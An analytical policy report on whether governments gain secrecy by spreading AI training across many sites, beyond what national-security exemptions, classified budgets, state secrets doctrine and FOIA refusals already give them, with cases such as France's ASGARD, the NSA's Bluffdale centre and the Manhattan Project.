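# Whether states gain anything from distributed training beyond what domestic exemptions already give

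## From whom would a state hide an AI training programme?

Distributed training means training one AI model on hardware at several distant sites under one coordinating body. Large companies use it mainly because a single site can rarely supply enough electricity for their biggest models. People who study AI governance think a government could also split a secret programme among many small sites in the hope that nobody outside notices any of them. But many governments already keep military work out of view through domestic exemptions, which free military, defence or national security work from legal duties that others must meet. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for those purposes. Secrecy law covers much of what the exemptions do not.

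Why would a defence ministry that is already legally exempt from the AI rules pay to train a large model on hardware spread over many sites?

France comes close to being an example of a state that hides its AI training. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) announced that it had ordered what it called Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI, to train and specialise models. It said the machine would have no internet connection and that only French citizens with security clearance would maintain it. But it also published the delivery date and the location, a single site at Mont-Valérien in the Paris suburb of Suresnes. The machine, ASGARD, has been running since September 2025, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

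Whether the ministry would gain by breaking up ASGARD depends on whom it would be hiding from. An exemption limits what the French parliament, courts and public can learn, but it does not constrain a foreign spy agency.

### What a training run needs

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeat the process many times. One chip would take far too long, so thousands work at once on different shares of the data and repeatedly merge their adjustments. Merging them requires very fast links, so engineers have normally put all the chips in one building.

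Analysts measure a run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). The sum is simple:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of top speed reached

Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used as a yardstick, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, according to the *Methodology* of the nonprofit Epoch AI. A hundred thousand H100s running for 90 days at a third of that speed would perform about 5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP). That is roughly the size of the training run behind xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, and estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Legal duties begin at 10^25 FLOP under the EU's AI Act and 10^26 under California's SB 53. Training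 compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a secret programme would have to grow too if it wanted to keep up.

Because sites use different chips, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of these draw about 10 megawatts, so the 100,000 in the example would need about 100 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $3.8 billion for a site of that size. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, and the cooling plant that removes it, the backup generators and the substation make a large AI site recognisable from above. Builders, technicians, researchers, guards and suppliers also each know something about the project.

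### One site, many sites, many owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes "distributed" from "decentralised" training, terms that writers often use interchangeably, by how many parties contribute hardware and how many places it sits in. xAI trained Grok 3 on its own chips in one place, which is ordinary centralised training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres but remained in charge throughout, which is distributed training. For INTELLECT-1, many contributors supplied chips on different continents, connected over the ordinary internet. The paper calls this kind decentralised training, in which no central body coordinates the work, but adds that nobody has yet built a fully decentralised system.

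A state programme has one body in charge, so it is distributed if it uses many sites. Dispersal is a state's choice to spread one programme's hardware across many sites.

Dispersal on its own is weak evidence of secrecy, because there are other reasons to spread training across sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run that would use spare capacity at 23 gas power plants and connect the sites with 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. (Despite the title, the run is distributed by the definitions above, because a single company would coordinate it.) In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) recommend that European governments use distributed training to combine the continent's existing hardware. Newer training methods make such plans easier by cutting data traffic between sites up to 500-fold.

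A ministry that handles classified data also has a reason to train at one site, because a programme at twenty sites needs a secure link to each one. When Sébastien Lecornu, then France's armed forces minister, explained the country's classified supercomputer in June 2024, he said it was "unthinkable" to run AI on potentially classified material over a network that was not completely secure, according to C4ISRNET's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024).

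### Four audiences

A state might hide an AI training programme from four audiences. They differ in what information they are entitled to request, what they can observe without asking, and what they can do with what they learn.

| Audience | What it can lawfully demand | What it can observe without permission | What it can do on finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature and courts | Documents, testimony and accounts, except where an exemption or secrecy law stands in the way | Budget totals, press reports, complaints from insiders | Cut the money, change the law, rule the programme unlawful |
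| The public | Records under freedom-of-information and planning law, with carve-outs for security | Buildings, power lines, commercial satellite images, company statements | Protest, vote, go to court, tell everyone else |
| Foreign intelligence services | Nothing | Satellite images, intercepted signals, chip purchases, hiring, human sources | Warn their own government, which may impose sanctions, speed up its own programme or attempt sabotage |
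| Treaty inspectors | Whatever the treaty grants, such as declarations and site visits | Little by themselves; member states and whistleblowers supply leads | Report a breach to the parties, which may act together |

The inspectors' row is hypothetical, since no treaty with inspectors yet covers AI training, but there are detailed proposals. Some include a chip registry, which records who holds each advanced AI chip and where. Many provide for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another party's request. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes inspections aimed specifically at finding undeclared clusters of chips. But under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, the inspecting body would depend mainly on the parties for key intelligence.

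Foreign intelligence services routinely break the laws of the states they watch, so they have many ways to monitor without permission. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they would start from people and organisations likely to do restricted work, and would use financial records to spot chip rentals or hiring. They may soon try harder. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants US agencies to develop "unilateral means of AI compute monitoring", meaning methods that don't need the monitored country's consent.

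Foreign intelligence services soon learn whatever the public knows, so a state that wants to hide something from a rival also has to hide it from its own press. Inspectors, in turn, would learn much of what they know from foreign intelligence services. Information passes far less freely from these services to the public, because an agency that has found a site may keep quiet to protect its source.

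### Five things to hide

A state may want to hide that an AI training programme exists, where it is, how big it is, what it is for, or how far it has got. An observer who learns one of these facts often still doesn't know the others.

The French ministry disclosed the existence, location and general purpose of its programme in a two-page press release. It described the size only with a superlative, gave no figure for computing speed, and can easily keep secret which models the machine trains and how well they work. Governments seem to guard information about their progress most habitually. Bertrand Rondepierre, who headed France's defence AI agency, told the French Ministry of Defence in an interview that "every nation talks about AI without ever saying too much about it", and that this made countries difficult to compare.

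Outsiders know the location, size and timetable of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, fairly well, even though the company did not set out to tell them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and data on chips to estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Its analysts dated the opening of one building partly from the blur of spinning fans on the cooling towers and the cars parked out front. The evidence does not show which models are trained there, and Epoch AI concedes that who uses a given site, and how much of it, is often secret.

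A rival could also have a fair idea of how many chips a country's firms hold and still be unable to locate half of them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but had found the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI's coverage of sites has since widened to an estimated 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, although this is a slightly different measure and the plausible range runs from 30% to 79%.

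The purpose of a training programme can become public before its other details. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan under which company models would learn from secret military data in accredited data centres. Readers learned the purpose of the training but not which buildings would house it.

An inspector with access to a site's electricity meter might detect training because it draws power in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a day of readings can reveal this rhythm even when the operator tries to disguise it. The best disguise in the study avoided detection in 13% of runs. Other work with a similar cycle also triggers a detection, so at most the inspector would learn that someone is probably training a model of some kind.

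The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists what an outside body could hope to verify: computing capacity, location, data use, compliance with declared protocols, and application, including military application. The list does not include how capable a model has become, and the board says elsewhere in the brief that present techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. To judge a programme's progress, outsiders would need test results or a source inside it.

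Dispersal works on only some of the five. It can make the place harder to find and the total size harder to work out from images of buildings. It does not reduce the number of researchers who know what the model is for or the number of chips a state must buy. Kryś and colleagues likewise note that the new training methods change how developers can use computing power without lowering the amount they need.

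### The added gain

The added gain is what dispersal contributes against one audience once existing exemptions and secrecy rules are counted. It can be written as

added gain = (p₀ − p₁) × C

where p₀ is the chance that the audience finds out if the programme stays at one site, p₁ is the chance that it finds out if the state disperses the programme, and C is the cost to the state of its finding out. The exemption is in force in both cases. "Finds out" has to refer to one particular thing, such as the place, because the chances differ from one thing to the next. The formula leaves out what dispersal itself costs, which a state would have to set against the gain.

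A fair estimate of what dispersal adds has to hold the exemption fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a parliamentary committee's chance of learning where a ministry trains its model is 70% without the exemption, 4% with it, and 3% with both the exemption and dispersal. Comparing the first figure with the last would credit dispersal with a reduction of 67 percentage points, when 66 of them came from the exemption. If discovery would cause the ministry 10 units of trouble, the gain from adding dispersal is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1 units.

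The gain can be close to zero for two reasons. If the exemption has already made discovery unlikely, p₀ is close to zero, and since p₁ cannot fall below zero, the gain cannot exceed p₀ × C. In the example, even perfect concealment would be worth only 0.4 units. If the exemption has made discovery harmless, C is close to zero, and so is the gain. A committee that learns of a lawful programme has no broken rule to act on. In practice C seldom reaches zero, because legislators can refuse to fund a legal programme and voters can dislike it. C can even be negative, when a state benefits from its programme being known. The French ministry boasted of having the biggest classified AI machine in Europe, presumably because it wanted allies, rivals and recruits to know.

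The exemption does not bind a foreign intelligence service, so p₀ may be high. C may be high too if the rival responds with sanctions or a faster programme of its own. If p₀ is 80%, p₁ is 50% and C is 100 units, the added gain is 30 units. These numbers are invented, like those for the committee, and whether dispersal lowers the chance by that much is an empirical question.

Splitting a programme across many sites might raise the chance that it is discovered, because every new site brings its own landlord, power contract and staff. If a single large site has a 20% chance of being given away by an insider, and each of ten small ones has an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one small site comes to light is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An audience that finds one of the ten learns that a programme exists and roughly what kind it is, but not how large it is or where the other nine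 sites are. Dispersal could therefore make the programme's existence harder to hide but its size easier to hide.

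## What do exemptions already keep from legislatures and courts?

An exemption lets a government withhold only what a law would otherwise require it to disclose, and AI law requires fairly little disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that sell the largest general-purpose models must document them for the European Commission's AI Office. The documentation covers the computation used in training, the training time and the energy consumed, but not the location of the chips. A ministry exempt from the Act can therefore keep the size of its training run secret, but it would not have had to disclose where its chips were anyway, and location is what distributed training hides best.

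### What "exclusively" means in the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to companies and governments alike. Most of the detail is in Recital 24, an explanatory passage that guides judges but is not binding by itself.

A firm that markets one system to both armies and police forces must comply with the Act. If an army lends a military system to a civilian relief operation, even temporarily, the Act covers that use, and whoever is using the system must make it comply. An army that adopts a civilian product has no obligations under the Act for its own use of it. France's defence ministry could indefinitely train models on ASGARD, its classified supercomputer, without the Act applying, but if it gave one to the police, the Act would cover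 that use.

The exemption is harder to apply to dual-use models, because Recital 24 covers AI systems (roughly, finished products), while the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP apply to the models inside them. If a company trains a large model, sells it to the public, and then trains a copy further on secret data for a defence ministry, it must document the public model. It is less clear whether the company has any duties to the AI Office for the secret version. Article 2(3) suggests that it doesn't, since that version is only for defence.

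The EU's Court of Justice could narrow the AI Act's national security exemption, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou. She argues that Article 2(3), which also exempts private firms, conflicts with the court's 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*. That ruling confined the national security exception to things governments do without private actors. Where a state places obligations on companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies and the court can review the measure. EU data protection law already applies this stricter reading. If a ministry trains on personal data that an internet provider first collected, data protection law still applies, even if the AI Act exempts the training. The European Convention on Human Rights also has no general exclusion for national security.

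This gives a European ministry a small legal reason not to disperse. A programme on one military site, with the ministry's own staff and machines, is close to the purely governmental activity that the court left alone. Renting space in fifteen commercial data centres would involve fifteen private companies. The legal risk may be slight, because the 2020 case was about obligations that states impose on companies, and a rental contract is not quite the same thing.

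### American rules aimed at companies

American law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, mostly binds companies. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its heavier duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish documents on how they follow best practice for safety, companies must report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws with the same kinds of duties, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws do not bind the Pentagon, because states cannot regulate federal operations unless Congress lets them. SB 53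 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

For a little over a year a federal rule did ask about places. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power as well. The order defined such a cluster as machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and able to perform 10^20 operations a second, which works out at about 50,000 H100s:

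10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000

A company with 100,000 H100s at one site would have had to report the site. If it had split the same chips evenly across ten sites, it would not have had to report them, though it would still have had to report the training run, because that duty depended on total computation. This is the clearest case in American law of dispersal changing what a company had to tell a regulator. But the order covered what companies reported to the executive branch, not what the executive branch reported to Congress, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

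His own administration has gone in another direction. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* says the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to build classified tests of models' hacking abilities, set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework around them. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework gives the government a 30-day preview of companies' new models. The tests and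 thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found no clear answer about which models it covers or who has access to it.

The order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April amount to it. Either way, the executive has shown that it can keep the terms of a major AI policy from most legislators without invoking an exemption or classifying all of those terms. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that some legislators had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc".

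### Do the 2026 bills reach the government's own models?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious federal proposals as of early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

The bill with the longest public history is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Its definitions describe companies much better than agencies. A "frontier developer" is an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Someone must also make the model available or use it in that commerce. Developers must publish a safety framework only if, over 36 months, they had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion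 on AI. A Defense Department laboratory could easily spend that much, but it has no revenue in the ordinary sense. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as California's does.

Under the July text, a large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and that clause makes no exception for models built for a government customer. If such a developer trained a secret model for the Pentagon, its published framework would at least have to cover such models, although the bill provides for redactions. If the Pentagon trained the model itself, probably nobody would have this duty. Who trains the model therefore matters a great deal, regardless of the number of training sites.

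Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three. They describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime, under which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. A rule triggered by release would not cover a ministry that keeps its model on classified machines. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented the outline as a set of duties for "frontier labs", with civil penalties and government oversight of the companies. As described, neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE AI Act would send outside inspectors into a government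 laboratory, though the definitions could still change before either becomes law.

One 2026 bill would bind the military directly. Schiff's HALO Act, announced in June, would regulate how the Defense Department uses AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026). It would place few requirements on the department for training a powerful model that it had not yet used for either purpose.

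### How a programme disappears from most of Congress

AI law therefore largely does not regulate the American government's own training. Older, more general rules determine what Congress learns about it.

No agency can spend money without an appropriation from Congress. The president sends Congress a public budget and a set of classified books. The committees that handle defence and intelligence settle the secret amounts in a classified annex, and the public law contains only broad lines with bland names. Every member votes on the totals. Members outside the committees can ask to read the annex in a secure room, but they cannot discuss it in public afterwards. The government publishes one total for each of its two intelligence budgets, which in fiscal year 2024 were $76.5 billion for the national programme and $29.8 billion for the military one. At Epoch AI's price of about $3.8 billion for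 a 100-megawatt site, a large AI training centre would take up about a twentieth of the national programme. Spending of that size would be easy to conceal within the published total, but hard to hide from the staff who write the annex.

The Pentagon can then restrict a project further by making it a special access programme, which only people on an approved list may know about. Some of these programmes are acknowledged, meaning their existence is public, while the existence of others is secret. Federal law requires the Pentagon to report its special access programmes to the defence committees every year, and to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The Secretary of Defense may leave a programme out of the report, making it a "waived" programme, after judging that including it would harm national security. The secretary must still give the information to the chair and senior minority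 member of each committee, usually counted as eight people. These members cannot tell their colleagues, and in practice they have few staff, if any, to help them judge what they hear.

A similar rule covers covert action, which American law defines as an operation to influence events abroad while hiding the government's part in it. The president must approve the operation in a written finding and inform the intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the heads of both parties on each intelligence committee. Training a model inside the United States does not influence anything abroad, so a training programme probably could not use this rule unless it were part of a larger operation. Otherwise, an intelligence agency would have to follow the ordinary rule and keep the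 two committees "fully and currently informed".

None of these procedures depends on where the hardware is. Only eight of 535 legislators would hear of a waived programme, whether it had one site or thirty.

### Why lawsuits rarely get started

A citizen who suspects a secret training programme must show a concrete personal injury before a judge will consider the case, a requirement called standing. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), a taxpayer asked the courts to make the CIA publish its accounts, and the Supreme Court held that being a taxpayer was not enough. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) made standing harder to establish. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they regularly spoke with likely targets. The court ruled five to four that their fear was too speculative. The injury had to be "certainly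 impending", and they could not prove that anyone had listened to them because the targets were secret. Someone who believes that a ministry has trained a model on their medical records would face the same problem, because the evidence they need to bring the case would itself be secret.

If a plaintiff does get past that stage, the government can claim the state secrets privilege. The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), began when an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, killing several people on board. Widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused. The Supreme Court laid down a procedure for such refusals:

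1. The head of the department responsible must make a formal claim after considering the matter personally.
2. The judge decides whether the circumstances make the claim reasonable, without forcing out the secret itself.
3. The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe, but no degree of need defeats a valid claim.

The justices accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the report. When the report became public about half a century later, it described poor maintenance and disclosed little or nothing about the secret equipment. The privilege can therefore hide embarrassing facts as well as secrets, and a court may not be able to tell which the privilege is hiding.

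A leak can remove both barriers. A few months after the *Clapper* decision, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a court order showing that the agency was collecting the call records of Verizon customers. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could prove that the surveillance affected it, which Amnesty had not been able to do. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed its case to proceed and held that the collection went beyond what Congress had authorised.

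### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute, so its Ministry of Defence doesn't need an exemption from one. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that national security requires an exemption, subject to appeal to a tribunal. A committee of parliamentarians oversees the intelligence agencies, but ministers can withhold sensitive information from it. British judges may see more than American ones. Since 2013 they have been able to hear secret evidence in closed sessions of civil cases, where a security-cleared advocate represents the excluded party. In the United States, a successful state secrets claim removes the evidence and sometimes ends the case.

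British ministers have also hidden a large programme from Parliament using little more than the way they presented their accounts. During the 1970s, successive governments paid for Chevaline, an upgrade to the Polaris nuclear missile, under general headings in the defence estimates. Parliament learned of the project in January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, announced that it had cost about £1 billion. The Commons Public Accounts Committee later complained that nobody had told it about the project.

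China needs no such arrangements, because it has no independent legislature or court to keep out. The National People's Congress approves a single figure for defence. Judges work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and the armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, which would have to approve any serious military AI programme. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that a military laboratory trains for its own use. In the earlier formula, C, the cost of being found out by this audience, is therefore close to zero, and hiding from its own legislature would not be China's reason for dispersing a secret training programme.

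### What stays open

Legislatures and courts in the United States and Europe can still check exempt programmes in several ways. Legislatures control money, and a committee that dislikes a secret programme can refuse to fund it for another year without explaining why in public. American law also forbids agencies to spend an appropriation on anything but its stated purpose, and the word "exclusively" in the AI Act's exemption sets a comparable limit. A programme that drifts from defence into policing can lose its exemption in Europe, or its lawful funding in America, even if it stays secret.

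Most American agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can audit classified work and reports to both Congress and the head of the agency. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an especially sensitive matter, but must explain the decision to Congress. These offices have been weaker since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

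Insiders can also legally take concerns to Congress. An employee of an intelligence agency with an urgent concern can report it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In August 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back. Congress received it only in late September, after the inspector general had told the committees that it existed. An agency head can therefore hold up a complaint, though in this case the delay was only a few weeks.

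### Hiding a programme from the committees themselves

For a lawful programme, dispersal adds next to nothing against legislatures and courts. Those with a right to know about the programme learn of it in briefings, and nobody else can demand the facts. This claim is weaker when a government conceals a programme from the committees entitled to know of it. An exemption doesn't help there because the concealment is illegal, and officials could lose their budget, jobs or liberty if it is discovered. In that case, both p₀ and C may be high.

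US officials have hidden programmes from Congress before. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off funding for rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff secretly funded them, partly with the proceeds of secret arms sales to Iran. This became public after a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales in November 1986. In June 2009 Leon Panetta, the CIA's new director, learned of a counterterrorism programme that the agency had kept from the congressional intelligence committees for about eight years. He cancelled it and told the committees the next day. Neither programme had a large building that could have given it away, so these cases are little guide to whether a programme with one could be kept secret.

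The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, had some of the largest buildings in the world. One factory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was half a mile long. The Brookings Institution's *Atomic Audit* (1998) puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge received $1.19 billion of this and Hanford, in Washington State, received $390 million, together 84% of the total. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

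Most of Congress nevertheless voted for the project without knowing what it was. President Roosevelt paid for the early work from funds under his own control and from the Army's construction budget. As costs rose, the War Department included the money in general budget lines for war production. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and his colleagues did not brief congressional leaders until 1944, when they told three from the House in February and four from the Senate in June. So only seven of 531 members officially knew what they were funding. The project cost roughly 0.6% of federal spending in the fiscal years 1942 to 1945. A $3.8 billion AI site would be about 0.4% of a $900 billion defence budget, so its small share would also make it easier to conceal.

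The size of the plants did attract attention. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war contracts, asked about the huge Hanford works near Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned to say that they belonged to a very important secret development, and Truman called off the inquiry. Truman already knew two of the five facts that a state might want to hide, that the plant existed and where it was. He did not know its purpose, and he did not get a full account until April 1945, when he was president. Twenty smaller plants might have made Stimson's call unnecessary, but they would not have protected the secret any better, because Truman's wartime deference had already protected it.

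A present-day committee would have less reason to be deferential. Since the 1970s and 1980s it has had statutes that entitle it to an answer, and an official who lies to it commits a crime. It would also need very little to start with, since it could ask about any undisclosed site it came across. The invented figures below show how this could turn out. Suppose that a single large site has a 30% chance of catching a committee's attention, and that the money and an insider each have a separate 20% chance of giving the programme away. The chance that the committee finds out is

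1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 55%

Now spread the programme over ten sites, each with a 3% chance of catching attention, so that all ten together have about 26%. The money leaves the same trail as before. If each site also carries the 5% insider risk of the earlier example, the combined insider risk is again about 40%, and the total becomes

1 − 0.74 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 64%

Dispersal has made discovery more likely. If the insider risk stays at 20% instead, the total chance of discovery is about 53%, two percentage points lower than without dispersal. The result therefore depends mostly on how many people at each new site know enough to reveal something useful. That number can be small. Tens of thousands of people helped enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, and most of them learned its purpose from the news of Hiroshima.

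## Can an exemption hide a data centre from the public?

Security exemptions let a government lawfully withhold any document about a secret data centre, which almost completely defeats citizens' right to request official records. They do much less to hide the site itself, because a town, a utility or a neighbour holds the evidence instead of a ministry. People can still notice the land sale, the gas turbines, the water use and the noise, or see the building in satellite images.

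### "Neither confirm nor deny"

The US Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to give their records to anyone who asks, with nine exemptions. One covers classified material, and another, Exemption 3, covers information that a separate statute protects. If admitting that a record exists would itself disclose something protected, the agency may refuse to say whether it has the record. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine while pretending to mine the seabed.

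A federal appeals court upheld this defence in May 2012, in a case brought by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. After hackers attacked Google in January 2010, newspapers reported that the company had contacted the National Security Agency (NSA). EPIC asked the NSA for its communications with Google, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. FindLaw has the full opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*.

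A 1959 law protects information about any of the NSA's activities, and the judges held that these include a relationship with a private company, whichever side made contact first. The NSA could refuse a request without searching its files or showing that disclosure would do harm. Press reports and a former NSA director's remark that working with companies like Google was "inevitable" did not weaken its position, because only an official acknowledgement from the agency itself would have done so.

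If the NSA trained a model in rented halls at fifteen commercial data centres, it could therefore refuse to say whether it had dealt with any of the landlords. It could do the same with a single landlord, so spreading the training across sites gives no extra protection against this kind of request. Few agencies have a statute as broad as the NSA's. A defence ministry would usually have to rely on classification instead, but American judges rarely overrule that either. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also lets public bodies refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information bearing on national security.

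### The water bill at Bluffdale

The NSA has a large data centre in Bluffdale, Utah, whose existence and location were public from the start. Officials had expected it to use more than a million gallons of water a day to cool its computers. Nate Carlisle, a reporter for the Salt Lake Tribune, asked the city how much water the data centre used. The city sold the NSA its water and had to answer under Utah's open-records law.

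Bluffdale refused to release the centre's water records, citing the NSA's objections. David Sherman, an NSA official, argued in a letter that anyone who knew the rate of water use could work out the centre's computing power, and from that "how much intelligence NSA is collecting and maintaining", as quoted by the political blog Daily Kos. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford, doubted this because data centres can be cooled in many ways. In March 2014 a state records committee voted 5–0 for release, according to Fox News' *Utah city ordered to release NSA center water usage numbers*. One member said the water belonged to the public, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records*.

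The records showed that the centre was using far less water than expected. It was paying the contract minimum, about $32,000 in January 2014, and not using all the water it paid for, according to the Associated Press' *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*. Electrical problems had delayed its opening, planned for October 2013, and the NSA had not said whether it was running yet, so the water bill was the best public clue to its progress.

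A state might want to hide five facts about a data centre: its existence, location, purpose, size and the details of its work. The NSA disclosed the existence and location of its data centre without resistance. It described the purpose only broadly, as protecting national security networks and watching for cyber threats. Most of what the public learned beyond that came from Edward Snowden's leaks, and nobody worked it out from the building. The NSA tried to keep the size secret but failed, although the figure that came out was hard to interpret. It kept the details of its work secret.

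Governments can close such gaps later. Soon after the ruling, Bluffdale's council voted to cut the state committee out of its appeals process, though the city attorney said the change had nothing to do with the Tribune's request. The Utah Legislature's *Government Records Access Revisions* (2022) made certain drinking water and wastewater data protected records. In 2026 Utah began requiring large data centres to report their water use, but the public will see only combined totals, according to News From The States.

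### Permits and neighbours

A government that builds on its own land avoids some local scrutiny. American towns generally cannot apply their planning rules to a federal base. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reported that local leaders may be unable to stop data centres the Pentagon is considering on or near bases.

Pollution law is harder to escape, because the Clean Air Act binds federal facilities much as it binds private ones. A base normally needs a permit for large diesel generators. The president can exempt a federal source for a year at a time, but must report each exemption to Congress. The law on hazardous waste has a similar clause, which President Clinton used in 1995 after former workers at Groom Lake, the Nevada test site better known as Area 51, sued over the burning of toxic waste there. He exempted the site from having to disclose classified information,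 but to do so he had to name it in a public document, at a time when the Air Force would say almost nothing about it.

Utah took a different route in 2026 with Stratos, a 40,000-acre energy and data centre project. The Undersecretary of the Air Force had asked a state body, the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), to find sites for independent power and computing, according to the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project*. MIDA can decide on land use as a city would, but politicians appoint its board (Knox and Cabrera, 2026, *5 things to know about MIDA*). County commissioners say they first heard of the project on 25 March, according to Fox 13. They held their first public meeting about it on 22 April and approved it on 4 May without taking comments, while hundreds of people protested.

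The military route therefore left residents twelve days between the first public meeting and the vote, but it did not remove the need for permits. The developer still needs state approval for air pollution, water discharges and water rights, and the public can comment on a draft air permit for 30 days. Opposition also led the developer, the investor Kevin O'Leary, to agree in June to halve the project's size, after the president of the state senate demanded a cut (Thurgood, *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half*, 2026). In August the governor called the approval process "not good" (The Salt Lake Tribune, *Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says*, 2026). Stratos was never a secret project, though, and a ministry trying to hide a data centre would probably choose a less famous developer.

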